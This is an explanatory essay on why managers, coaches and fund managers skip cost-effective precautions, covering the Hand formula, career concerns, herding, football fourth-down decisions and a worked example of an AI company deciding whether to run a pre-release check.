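# Why decision-makers skip safety measures that are worth their cost

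## What does it mean to skip a statistically optimal safety measure?

People and organisations regularly skip precautions that, on the evidence they have, would save more than they cost. Supervisors put off maintenance until machines fail, and managers pick the option they can most easily defend. Economists, psychologists and organisational researchers have studied this behaviour in settings from factories to professional sport. It also matters for newer decisions by AI companies about how much testing, delay and restriction a model needs before public release. Proposed causes range from fear of losing one's job to pressure from competitors. Comparing these causes requires a few definitions, because "worth its cost" can mean different things to the decision-maker, the company and everyone else.

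A safety measure is an action that lowers the chance or size of a harm but requires giving up some money, time, performance or standing. The decision-maker is the person who chooses whether to take it.

The best-known rule for weighing such a measure comes from an American court case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the day before, so nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the judge, Hand (1947), reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is liable if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability that the barge breaks away, and L is the injury that follows if it does. Hand did not estimate any of these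 quantities, and he held only that the company should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

The expected loss, PL, is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. It is the average loss per occasion over a long run of similar occasions. Few measures eliminate a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare a measure's cost with how much it lowers the expected loss. A choice is statistically optimal if it has the best expected result for a stated aim, given what the decision-maker could have known at the time.

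### The release example

Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. If it releases now, there is a 2% chance of an accident that would cost $200 million. A further check would lower that chance to 1%, but the delay would cost $1 million.

| | Skip the check | Run the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $0 | $1 million |
| Chance of an accident | 2% | 1% |
| Expected accident loss | $4 million | $2 million |
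| Expected total cost | $4 million | $3 million |

The check has an expected benefit of $2 million and a net gain of $1 million. If the company bears all the costs, including the accident's, it should run the check. The estimates leave some room for error, since the check would still break even if the delay cost $2 million, the accident cost only $100 million, or the check removed half a percentage point of risk instead of a whole one.

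Over 100 such releases, the company would spend $100 million on checks and avoid, on average, one accident costing $200 million. The checks are therefore worth their cost, even though they make no difference in about 99 of the 100 releases. Real decisions, especially those about AI, rarely involve such clear figures.

### Optimal for which aim, and on what knowledge

The clause "if the company bears all the costs" matters because a measure can be optimal for society but not for the company, or the reverse. A private payoff is what a choice is worth to the decision-maker or the company, as opposed to everyone affected. *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2015) uses the term "energy paradox" for when people don't use a technology that would pay off for them, and "energy-efficiency gap" for when they don't use one that would pay off for society. A company that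 skips a check because other people would suffer the accident may be acting sensibly in its own interest, which corresponds to the gap rather than the paradox.

A manager's interests can also differ from the company's. Farnam Street's *Defensive Decision Making*, a short essay on a business blog, recalls a manager who preferred one option but chose another because she could defend it if things went wrong. She would have chosen differently if she had owned the firm. One anecdote doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but it does show that a company's decisions are usually made by individuals in it.

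Even a decision-maker with no private stake has to decide which outcomes count and how much. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto, describes how American wildlife officials used a model to set duck-hunting rules. In a dry year with few ducks, the model still recommended a generous season. The model had a learning component, and a heavy harvest in a poor year would have taught the officials a lot. The technical team adopted the recommendation, but none of the regulatory teams used the full season. Whether they rejected the optimal choice depends on how much the knowledge gained should count against the additional ducks killed.

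The problem is harder when the losses fall on different people. The release example adds dollars together regardless of who loses them. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls this ethically controversial and proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. Suppose the $200 million accident would cost 200 million people a dollar each. The check would then save each person one cent in expectation and cost a single firm $1 million, so it would fail the pairwise comparison. If the same total loss fell on one victim, the check would pass easily. The release example uses the simplest aim, the lowest expected total cost, but other aims are respectable.

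Optimal choices also end badly some of the time. A company that runs the check still has an accident in one release out of 100, and the accident does not make the check a mistake. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who described a decision as a bet whose quality depends "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome." Amstat News classifies decisions by whether the decision was good or bad and whether the result was good or bad. A good decision with a bad result is what poker players call a bad beat. A bad decision with a good result is dumb luck, which Otto considers the most damaging combination because people are rewarded for it before anyone notices the flaw. In the release example, a company that skips the check has a 98% chance of being rewarded this way.

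Results do carry some information, though. Judging a decision by how it turned out is known as outcome bias, but Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a clue. In the release example, suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the company ran the check or skipped it. After an accident, the outsider should put the chance that the company skipped the check at two in three, since accidents are twice as common without it. That is a fair reason to open an inquiry. After a release with no accident, the chance falls only from 50% to 49.7%, so the outsider has learned almost nothing about whether the company ran the check.

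### Three explanations for a skipped measure

If the company skips the check, the decision-maker may be pursuing another aim. She may accept every figure in the table and still prefer to release now because her bonus depends on the launch date. Or she may have misjudged the odds or the costs. For example, she may think the check would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, which would make it worth $200,000, less than its $1 million cost. She may also know something that the analyst does not. Perhaps an earlier test already brought the risk down to 1%, and this check would lower it only to 0.8%, for a benefit of $400,000, so the analyst is mistaken and she is right to skip it.

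Gerarden and colleagues, economists who study energy use, give a similar list of explanations for unused energy-saving equipment, sorted into market failures, behavioural effects and modelling flaws. The market failures include conflicts of interest, as when a landlord buys the boiler and a tenant pays for the fuel. The behavioural effects include short-sightedness and inattention. The modelling flaws are mistakes by the analyst, who may overlook adoption costs, ignore the product's drawbacks or assume that every user resembles the average one. These groups do not match the three explanations above exactly. Missing information, for example, counts as a market failure here, but its effect is a misjudgement. Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, may or may not be a misjudgement, depending on whether the person would stand by that weighting on reflection.

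Analysts' errors deserve more attention than they usually get. An analyst who reports that people are skipping a worthwhile measure has usually estimated its costs and benefits as an outsider, and a mistake in either estimate can make the measure look worthwhile when it isn't.

Evidence can distinguish the three explanations, at least in principle. If the decision-maker has another aim, changing her private payoff should change her choice even if she learns nothing new. If she has misjudged the measure, accurate figures should change her choice even if her payoff stays the same. And if she knows better than the analyst, people who adopt the measure should find that it saves less than predicted or has costs the analyst left out.

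*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2014) reports something close to this test on makers of soccer balls in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers had invented a metal die that cuts more pentagons from each sheet of artificial leather. They estimated that it lowered total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. They gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms, but 15 months later only five had used it for more than 1,000 balls. One of the largest firms in the cluster, which had received nothing free, had bought 32 dies on nine occasions, which is evidence against a hidden defect in the die as the reason for the low uptake.

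The most common reason firms gave for not adopting the die was that their cutters refused to work with it. More than 90% of firms paid purely by the piece, so cutters stood to lose income because the die slowed them down at first, even though the owner stood to gain. Some cutters told their employers that the die was no good. The researchers then split the firms at random into two groups. They reminded owners in one group of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In the other group, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wage each for showing him that they could use the die. The two payments totaled $270, while the estimated average saving was $1,740 a month. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of those offered the payments went on to adopt it, and none of those given only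 the reminder did. *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a later summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that one firm without the payment offer had adopted the die within a year.

This is good evidence that another aim was involved and that reminding people of the facts was not enough. It less clearly separates that aim from other explanations. The groups of 13 were small, and the payment came with information, since the owner heard the pay problem explained and could watch his own workers use the die. Two of the explanations also applied within the same firm: the cutters were protecting their wages, and the owners misjudged the die partly because the cutters had misled them. Atkin and colleagues also could not tell whether owners had failed to think of a different pay scheme or had thought of one and found it too troublesome.

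A month of production is enough to show whether a die works, but not whether a check prevents rare accidents. An analyst would need roughly 2,300 releases with the check and as many without it to distinguish an accident rate of 2% from one of 1% by counting accidents, at the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power). No company has that record. But a company can keep a log of what people knew and when, written at the time, as Amstat News recommends for shared projects. If the log shows that the manager believed the check would cut the rate from 2% to 1% and skipped it anyway, misjudgement is an unlikely explanation. If the manager recorded 1.9% instead, or cited the earlier test, the inquiry can examine those claims. However, a decision-maker with something to hide can write a misleading log.

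### Why the cost weighs more than the benefit

Even a decision-maker who accepts the figures in the release example will find the $1 million cost easier to see than the $2 million benefit. The cost is certain, it arrives within weeks, and everyone in the company knows who ordered the delay. The benefit is an average over many releases, most of which would have had no accident anyway, and when the check does prevent one, nobody can say which release it was. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes the same imbalance in more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their processes. A supervisor who defers preventive maintenance gets more output immediately, while the machines take time to wear out. Because the damage appears slowly and far from its cause, managers rarely trace it to the skipped maintenance. The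 paper draws on interviews, company records and a simulation model, so it is better evidence of how this happens than of how often. *Do football teams punt too much?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests a similar reason why American football coaches kick the ball away too often on fourth down: nobody sees what the team would have gained by keeping it. A manager may therefore skip the check because she underrates a benefit she will never observe, or because she rates it correctly but expects that her superiors will not.

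## What do decisions with a calculable best choice show?

In most companies, an outsider cannot tell whether a manager was wrong to skip a check, because nobody can calculate which choice was better. That calculation is possible more often in professional sport than in most fields, because the aim is to win, leagues publish a record of every play, and coaches face the same choices thousands of times. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005) used American football to test the standard economic assumption that competition pushes firms towards the choices that serve them best. The assumption seemed likely to hold in football, because head coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of their jobs changed hands annually, and any coach could copy a rival's tactics by watching him.

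### Fourth down

A football team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to move it 10 yards towards the opponent's goal line. If it gains the 10 yards, it starts again with a first down. If it carries the ball over the goal line, it scores a touchdown, which is worth six points, and the kick that follows almost always adds a seventh.

A team on fourth down has three options. It can "go for it" by running an ordinary play to gain the remaining yards, but if the play falls short, the opponent takes over where it ended. It can punt, kicking the ball far down the field so that the opponent starts from a worse position. If it is close enough, it can try to kick the ball between the posts for a field goal, worth three points. Kicking is the cautious choice and was the customary one for decades.

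These options lead to different field positions as well as different scores, so Romer needed a way to express a position in points. He collected the play-by-play records of 732 National Football League (NFL) games from the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons and defined 101 situations, consisting of a first down at each yard line and two kinds of kickoff. The value of a situation is the average number of points by which the team with the ball will outscore an equally good opponent from then on:

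V(i) = E[P + B × V(j)]

V(i) is the value of the current situation, E is the average over all the ways the play might go, P is the net points scored before the next situation, and V(j) is the value of that situation. B is 1 if the same team still has the ball and −1 if the opponent does.

Each value depends on the others, so an analyst can start by setting them all to zero, calculate the average result of each situation from the recorded plays, use those averages as the new values, and repeat until the values stop changing. Romer used a regression method that gives identical results. He analyzed only the first quarter of each game, when teams have little reason to adjust their tactics to the score or the clock.

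A first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, because the opponent is likely to outscore it from there. The value reaches zero at about the 15-yard line and then rises by roughly a point every 18 yards. A team that scores must then kick off, which gives its opponent a position worth 0.6 points, so a field goal is worth 2.4 points overall and a touchdown about 6.4.

With these values, one of Romer's cases is simple enough to check by hand. Early in the game, a team faces fourth down two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points. Going for it is worth 6.4 points if it succeeds. If it fails, the opponent has the ball next to its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that has just failed. The two options are equal when the chance of success, p, satisfies

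6.4p + 1.5(1 − p) = 2.4

which gives p of about 18%. The actual chance was about 45%. Going for it was therefore worth about 3.7 points, or 1.3 more than kicking. Since each extra point early in a game raised the chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points, the better choice added about 3 percentage points, which is a great deal for one play. Teams in Romer's sample faced this decision nine times and kicked all nine times.

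Teams kicked too often across the whole field. In a team's own half, going for it was better on average when the team needed about four yards or less, yet teams usually kicked even when they needed only one. Romer counted 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs on which going for it was the better choice, and teams kicked on 959 of them. On the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, they went for it nine times. Almost all of the mistakes were therefore kicks, whereas careless coaches would have made mistakes in both directions.

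The 959 kicks lost teams an average of only 0.35 points each, and a team faced fewer than one such decision per first quarter. Better first-quarter choices would have raised a team's chance of winning a game by about 0.5 percentage points. Romer's rough estimate for the whole game was 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. Luck typically moves an average team's total by three or four wins over that period, so a coach could not have seen the effect of these choices in his own results.

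### Replacing the goalkeeper

Ice hockey has a similar decision, in which the better choice looks even more reckless. A team losing near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its own goal empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018), who come from investment management, calculated when a team should do this and treated the decision as a lesson about risk.

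Based on scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds with both goalkeepers in place. When a team removed its goalkeeper, its own chance rose to 1.18% and its opponent's to 2.58%. Removing the goalkeeper therefore makes the team fall further behind on average.

But the league awards points for results, and a team that loses by two goals gets no fewer than a team that loses by one. A win earns two points, a loss in regular time earns none, and Asness and Brown valued a tie at the end of regular time at 1.5, since either team might then win in overtime. They worked backwards from the end of the game. With ten seconds left and a one-goal deficit, removing the goalkeeper is worth 0.0118 × 1.5, or about 0.018 points, while keeping him is worth 0.0065 × 1.5, or about 0.010. With 20 seconds left, each option leads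 to a situation with ten seconds left, and the analyst already knows what those situations are worth. In general, removing the goalkeeper with a score difference of s and t seconds left has the value

0.9624 × V(s, t − 10) + 0.0118 × V(s + 1, t − 10) + 0.0258 × V(s − 1, t − 10)

where V is the value of the better option ten seconds later. The three terms cover the cases in which nobody scores, the team scores and the opponent scores. A similar formula with the 0.65% rates gives the value of keeping the goalkeeper for now.

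Repeating the comparison at ten-second steps shows that a team should remove its goalkeeper with 5 minutes 40 seconds left if it is one goal down, and with 11 minutes 40 seconds left if it is two goals down. NHL coaches usually waited until the last minute or so.

The same scoring rates show how the move can look reckless and still lower the risk of losing. Suppose a team is one goal down with 5:40 left. Its chances for the next goal are as follows.

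| When the goalkeeper leaves | Team scores next and ties the game | Opponent scores next | Nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| With 1:00 left | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| With 5:40 left | 23% | 50% | 27% |

When a trailing team removes its goalkeeper at once, instead of waiting for the final minute, it doubles the chance that the opponent scores next. But the team would lose anyway if nobody scored. If we ignore anything that happens after the next goal, removing the goalkeeper at once lowers the chance of losing from 80% to 77%. The move looks reckless to a spectator who counts goals, even though it is a small precaution against defeat.

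The exact time depends on the inputs. If the extra attacker raised the scoring rate to only 0.88%, a quarter less than Asness and Brown assumed, the best time would be with about 2:30 remaining. The rate would have to be nearly 40% lower to justify waiting until the final minute. Most of the earlier models they reviewed put the best time between about 1:30 and 4:00 remaining, and all recommended acting earlier than coaches did.

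A coach can also see where the puck is. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, added the puck's location to a version of the model with higher scoring rates (1.97% and 4.3%), in which the best time to remove the goalkeeper is with 6:10 left. They assumed that a coach who removes his goalkeeper cannot put him back for a minute. If play restarts near the opponent's goal, the best time is with 9:10 left. If it restarts near the team's own goal, the coach should wait until the last ten seconds. A coach who hesitates with 5:40 left may therefore be right on that occasion, but this cannot explain why coaches almost never acted early.

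### Whether the coaches knew better

Romer tested several ways in which coaches might have been right to kick.

Sensible risk avoidance does not seem to justify the kicks. A team that needs any score to win may reasonably prefer a certain three points to a gamble on seven. But Romer estimated that early in a game, three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven raised it by 16.2, so seven points were worth slightly more than seven-thirds as much as three. A dislike of losing cannot justify the kicks either, because a coach who hates to lose should still choose whatever makes losing least likely. Even teams that were behind, and so had reason to gamble, went for it on only 596 of the 1,147 occasions when the first-quarter analysis favoured it.

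Coaches also know about injuries, the weather and the strength of the opposing defence, but this knowledge could explain the figures only if it favoured kicking almost every time. In their own half of the field, teams went for it on only seven of 512 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. If coaches were picking out the rare occasions when a play was especially likely to work, their attempts should have succeeded more often than Romer estimated. He had based his estimates on third-down plays because fourth-down attempts were so rare. The average results of 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts, taken from almost the whole game, were nearly identical to those estimates.

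A failed attempt might also demoralise a team. Romer examined the plays that followed 636 very bad plays and 628 touchdowns and found no sign that either affected them. He also cited research that found little momentum in other sports, including a famous study that concluded the basketball player's "hot hand" was an illusion. The basketball evidence has since weakened, though Romer's own test does not depend on it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, commenting on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Going for it on 4th down*, points out that two economists later reanalysed the original shots and found that the hot hand was real. He warns researchers against a "bias bias", the habit of seeing errors in practitioners' intuition where there are none. Gelman replies that fourth down is a better-defined problem, in which a coach has a clear alternative.

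A more serious criticism is that fourth-down advice may be imprecise. Analysts now estimate the chance of winning directly, using models fitted to hundreds of thousands of plays. But every play in a game shares the same result, so the data contain much less information than the number of plays suggests. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) measured the resulting uncertainty in *Analytics, have some humility*. They drew 101 new datasets at random from the historical record, refitted their model to each one, and counted how often it gave the same recommendation. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of the refitted models produced it.

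Only 48% of fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022 met that standard, and 27% were uncertain, meaning that fewer than 67% of the models agreed. In one 2023 game, going for it was a strong choice under a popular model, with a gain of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal. Brill and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 5. The field goal came out ahead in about 44% of their refitted models, and with this much uncertainty an analyst had no good grounds for criticising the coach.

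Changing one number makes the release example similarly doubtful. Suppose the company estimated that the check would lower the chance of an accident to 1.4% instead of 1%. The check would still save $1.2 million and cost $1 million. But if the true figure were 1.6%, it would save only $800,000, and the manager would be right to skip it.

Other flaws in the data tend to make the advice too bold. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) summarises two. Teams that expect to succeed are more likely to go for it, so the record of past attempts overstates how well an average team would do. The public data also round distances to whole yards, so plays needing two inches and 71 inches both appear as "one yard to go".

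Even so, there is good evidence that coaches kicked too often. When Brill and colleagues looked only at plays where they were confident of the best choice, coaches chose correctly on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked but only 49% of those where they should have gone for it. The 49% may be somewhat too low, because the resampling method does not correct for flaws in the model itself. But the imbalance is large, and it also appears in Romer's older data, which he analyzed with a simpler method.

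### Another aim, or an error?

Romer offered two possible explanations for his result. Coaches, owners or fans might care about something besides winning, such as avoiding a sudden drop in the team's chances during the game. Or coaches might want only to win but misjudge how to do it, because they rely on experience and intuition.

A dislike of sudden drops in the chance of winning would have to be strong to explain why teams punt. Romer considered a team early in the game that needs one yard and is between 35 and 40 yards from the opponent's goal line. If the team punts, its chance of winning is about 51%. If it tries for the yard, the chance rises to 57% when the play succeeds and falls to 47% when it fails. The play succeeds 64% of the time, so trying gives an average chance of a little over 53%. Teams in this position tried for the yard about half the time. A coach who finds the two options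 equally attractive must give a fall in the chance of winning about three times the weight of an equal rise.

Sandholtz and colleagues estimated how cautious coaches were from their choices between 2014 and 2022. They assumed that a coach ranks his options by a chosen percentile of the possible results instead of by the average. A low percentile means he focuses on what happens if things go badly. Coaches generally acted as if they used low percentiles, especially in their own half of the field. In the opponent's half, when their team had less than a 5% chance of winning, their choices matched those of a model that maximises the chance of winning. These estimates describe the coaches' caution well but do not explain it, because the method assumes that coaches choose what they want, and a coach who misjudges the odds can produce the same pattern.

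Romer proposed that coaches' later behaviour would show which of his two readings was right. If they kicked because of a settled preference, they would continue to do so, but if they were mistaken, they would gradually correct their decisions as data and computing power improved.

NFL teams did start going for it more often on fourth down. When they needed one yard, they went for it less than half the time as late as 2017, but 69% of the time early in the 2020 season, according to NBC Sports' *fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). Teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts each in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. WTOP News' *NFL’s wild-card weekend was full of fourth-down fun and folly* (2026) reports that punts fell to a record low of 3.55 per team per game that same year.

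The decline in punts overstates the change in coaches' thinking. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* attributes part of the decline to new kickoff rules, which let teams start closer to the opponent's goal, and to kickers who can now score from much further away. The figures for plays needing one yard are better evidence because they compare similar decisions.

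The growth in attempts also helps test whether coaches had good private reasons to kick. If they had, the extra attempts should have failed more often and lowered the overall success rate. Instead, the rate rose from 45% in 2019, by NBC Sports' count, to 55% (462 of 837 attempts) with one week left in the 2025 season, by Fox Sports' count. This comparison is only suggestive, because teams may now be attempting a larger share of short, easy plays, but it doesn't support the idea that coaches had good reason to hold back.

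Removing the goalkeeper late in a hockey game is traditionally credited to a Boston coach who did it with a minute left in a 1931 playoff game. In 2018, Asness and Brown wrote that coaches had only recently begun to do it earlier and were still doing it far too late.

The football trend is evidence against a fixed preference for kicking and is consistent with an error that coaches slowly corrected. It is harder to explain why the correction took so long, because coaches with millions of dollars at stake could have read the research much earlier. Two researchers, one of them an NFL quarterback, published a paper in 1978 arguing that teams should go for it more often, and Romer's fuller analysis was available by 2005. Yet Fox Sports dates the "revolution" to 2017, when bold fourth-down decisions helped Philadelphia win the championship.

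Gelman suggests that the error may have lasted so long because later coaches kept tactics developed when scores were low and field position mattered more. Spectators grew so used to these tactics that nobody asked whether they were right. Unusual tactics also had a poor reputation because weak teams used them as a last resort, so people could easily have associated going for it with losing.

Asness and Brown give more weight to coaches' own incentives. They argue that owners and fans reward a coach for appearing competent, which is not quite the same as winning, and criticise a failed decision more harshly if it was unusual. If so, the best choice for the coach himself changes with custom, because a failed attempt no longer makes him look foolish once several successful teams regularly go for it. Romer's test cannot distinguish this explanation from learning, since either would produce a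 gradual move towards the better choice. A study of college coaches at risk of dismissal tests the role of job security more directly.

Coaches still face criticism for bold decisions that fail. In the 2026 season, Detroit's coach, Dan Campbell, went for it on fourth down from his own 24-yard line with the score tied and less than five minutes left. The official distance was one yard, but tracking data put it closer to two, and a statistical model rated the decision a toss-up. The play failed. Detroit won, but Sports Illustrated ran the headline *Dan Campbell's Puzzling Fourth-Down Calls Nearly Cost Lions in Win Over Packers*. Coaches also still differ in how often they take such chances. In November, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (Smith, 2026) described the game as a meeting of the two coaches who took the most chances on fourth down.

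### Caution and custom

In both sports, the better choice is the bolder one, whereas a safety measure is usually the cautious choice. The findings therefore do not show that people generally take too many risks. If managers were cautious in the same way as coaches, they would run too many checks. In some settings, incentives do produce too much caution.

The tendency to stick with the customary choice does carry over. Coaches kept kicking on fourth down and keeping the goalkeeper in place, as everyone expected, long after analysts had shown that these choices lost games. In a company that normally releases its models on schedule, a manager who orders an extra check is like a coach who goes for it on fourth down, because she has departed from the usual practice and people will notice the delay. If the company normally runs the check, a manager has to justify skipping it, so the check may survive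 even after it has stopped being worth its cost.

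## How can fear for one's job make the worse choice rational?

Employers cannot see a manager's ability directly, so they infer it from her results and from how she got them. If she departs from custom, she gives them something to judge her by. She therefore considers what each option would lead employers to believe about her ability, as well as what it would do for the company. This effect on her choices is called a career concern.

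Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, set out the standard model. A result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. The employer sees only the total, and pays a wage based on what he expects the manager to produce. After each result he revises his estimate of her ability:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (actual result − expected result)

Here k is the share of any surprise that he puts down to ability instead of luck. It shrinks as her record grows. If he begins as unsure about her ability as about luck, k is 1/2 for her first result, 1/3 for her second and 1/11 for her tenth, so early results can decide whether her career succeeds. A manager's wish to look able can be good for the company, because it makes her work hard. Holmström concluded that career motives help or harm depending on how closely what builds a manager's reputation matches what earns the firm money. *Corrigendum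 to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected some of the mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

When accidents are rare, a single accident hurts a manager's reputation much more than a single release without one helps it. Suppose half of all managers are able and have an accident in 1% of releases, while the rest have one in 3%. After a release without an accident, the chance that a new manager is able rises from 50% to 50.5%. After an accident, it falls to 25%. If her employer keeps only managers with at least a 40% chance of being able, she needs 34 releases in a row without an accident before she can keep her job after one.

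### Failing alone and failing in company

An employer can also see whether a manager did what others in her position were doing. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how this can lead managers to copy one another even when they have good reason not to.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment, and the follower sees what the leader chose. Each manager privately receives a good or bad signal about whether the investment will pay off. The signal is informative if she is able and noise if she is less able, but neither manager knows which she is.

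Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to see the same thing, because they look at the same real features of the market, while less able managers see unrelated noise. An event that nobody could have foreseen will therefore mislead all the able managers together. Two managers who agree are more likely to both be able, and if they disagree, at least one of them probably isn't.

A numerical version shows how much this matters. Suppose half of managers are able and the investment is equally likely to pay or lose. An able manager's sign is right 80% of the time, two able managers always see the same sign, and a less able manager's sign is a coin toss. If the employer assumes that each manager acts on her own sign, he will revise the follower's chance of being able from 50% to one of these figures:

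| The follower's choice | The investment pays | The investment loses |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, as the leader did | 65% | 46% |
| Invests, though the leader did not | 53% | 13% |

Losing money alongside the leader costs the follower 4 points of reputation. Losing it alone costs her 37.

If the leader declines to invest but the follower has a good sign, the two signs cancel out, and the investment still has a 50% chance of paying. If the follower invests, her reputation will end up at either 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If she declines, the employer will assume that she had a bad sign too, and her reputation will average 56%, so she declines. An employer who understands her reasoning will learn nothing from her choice and leave his estimate at 50%, but that is still better for her than 33%.

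The follower would have made the same choice whatever she knew, so her information is wasted. Likewise, if the leader invests, the follower invests too despite a bad sign, even if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The managers care only about their reputations, with no bonus or share in the profits, and employers observe both the choice and its outcome. Scharfstein and Stein also believed that herding required able managers' errors to be at least partly correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this correlation is necessary only in special cases, such as the even odds above. If the investment has a 60% chance of paying and the leader invests, a follower with a bad sign will copy her even if their information is independent. Investing would leave the follower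 with an average reputation of 48%, compared with 42% for declining, because investing is more likely to turn out to be right.

### When an accident costs the manager her job

In the release example, the check gives the company a net gain of $1 million, but running it may put the manager's job at greater risk. Suppose any accident would get her dismissed. If she skips the check, her risk of losing her job is 2%. If she runs it, her risk is 1% plus whatever the delay adds, since her superiors may blame her for a late launch. Skipping the check is safer for her job if the delay adds more than 1 percentage point, which would take only slightly more than one dismissal per 100 delayed launches.

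If the delay adds 1.5 points, skipping the check lowers her risk of dismissal from 2.5% to 2%. If her job is worth $2 million to her, that reduction is worth $10,000 to her, but it costs the company an expected $1 million. If she understands this and still skips the check, she is making a defensive decision, meaning that she protects herself by choosing an option she believes is worse for the organisation.

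An employer who becomes more forgiving of accidents can make the problem worse. If he forgives half of them, a decision-maker's risk of being fired over an accident is 1% without the check and 0.5% with it. The check now protects her job half as much, but the penalty for delay is unchanged. Skipping the check is therefore better for her job if the delay would add more than half a percentage point to her risk of being fired, down from a full point before.

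Whether a manager followed the usual practice can matter even more than the accident rate. Suppose her employer forgives three-quarters of accidents when she followed it and none when she didn't.

| What the employer does after an accident | Risk of dismissal if she skips the check | Risk if she runs it, before counting the delay | Added risk from delay that makes skipping safer |
|---|---|---|---|
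| Always dismisses her | 2% | 1% | More than 1 point |
| Forgives half of accidents | 1% | 0.5% | More than 0.5 points |
| Usually forgives custom, and skipping is customary | 0.5% | 1% | Any |
| Usually forgives custom, and running the check is customary | 2% | 0.25% | More than 1.75 points |

When skipping the check is customary, running it doubles the manager's risk of dismissal even though it halves the chance of an accident. This may overstate the effect, because an employer might see an extra check as diligence. An accident after an unusual check shows only that the check was imperfect, whereas an investor who defies the crowd and loses money has shown poor judgement. But the manager's critics could still say that she spent $1 million and missed the danger.

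### Coaches and fund managers

Romer could not tell whether football coaches kicked too often by mistake or to protect themselves. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018) offers a better test, using head coaches in American college football. It used historical data to predict, before each season, which coaches would lose their jobs after it and which would win promotion, and then examined their decisions on fourth down. Coaches at greater risk of dismissal went for it less often, and those with better prospects of promotion did so more often. Insecure coaches were therefore more likely to make choices that lowered their teams' chances of winning.

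The predictions of dismissal used only information from before the season, because failed fourth-down attempts could themselves get a coach fired. An error that all coaches share cannot explain why those with secure jobs decide differently from those without. But coaches at risk of dismissal may also be worse at judging the odds, or have weaker teams that gain less from going for it. Because the study is not an experiment, it supports the idea that job security affects decisions but does not prove it.

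Mutual funds provide a more detailed record because their returns are public and researchers can see how unusual a manager's choices were. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who had sole charge of American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if he left his fund and then either dropped out of a large industry database or managed less money than before, which happened in 15.5% of the 1,320 yearly records. Some of these managers may have left by choice, but only four of the 98 who dropped out of the database were over 60, so few were retiring.

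A return 10 percentage points below average raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger. We would expect this difference from Holmström's model, since employers know less about younger managers, but older managers may also be harder to remove for other reasons.

Younger managers also had more to lose from a bad year than to gain from a good one. For those under 45, each point of risk-adjusted return below the market's raised the chance of dismissal by 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A young manager whose returns match the market's might consider a bet equally likely to put him five points ahead or behind. Losing would add 8.6 points to his chance of dismissal, and winning would take off 1.6. On average, the bet costs his investors nothing but makes him 3.5 points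 more likely to lose his job. Chevalier and Ellison found no clear asymmetry among older managers.

They also tested whether managers are more likely to be dismissed if they fail alone than if they fail alongside others. They measured how far each fund's mix of industries differed from the average for similar funds, and compared managers with the same returns. Among managers who trailed the market, a mix one standard deviation further from the average raised the risk of dismissal by 4.5 percentage points at age 35 and 2.7 points at age 45. Unusual holdings also seemed to raise the risk by about 2 points for 35-year-olds who beat the market, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

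As these penalties would suggest, younger managers held more conventional portfolios than older managers. They also took less of the risk that comes from a fund's own choice of investments rather than from movements in the whole market.

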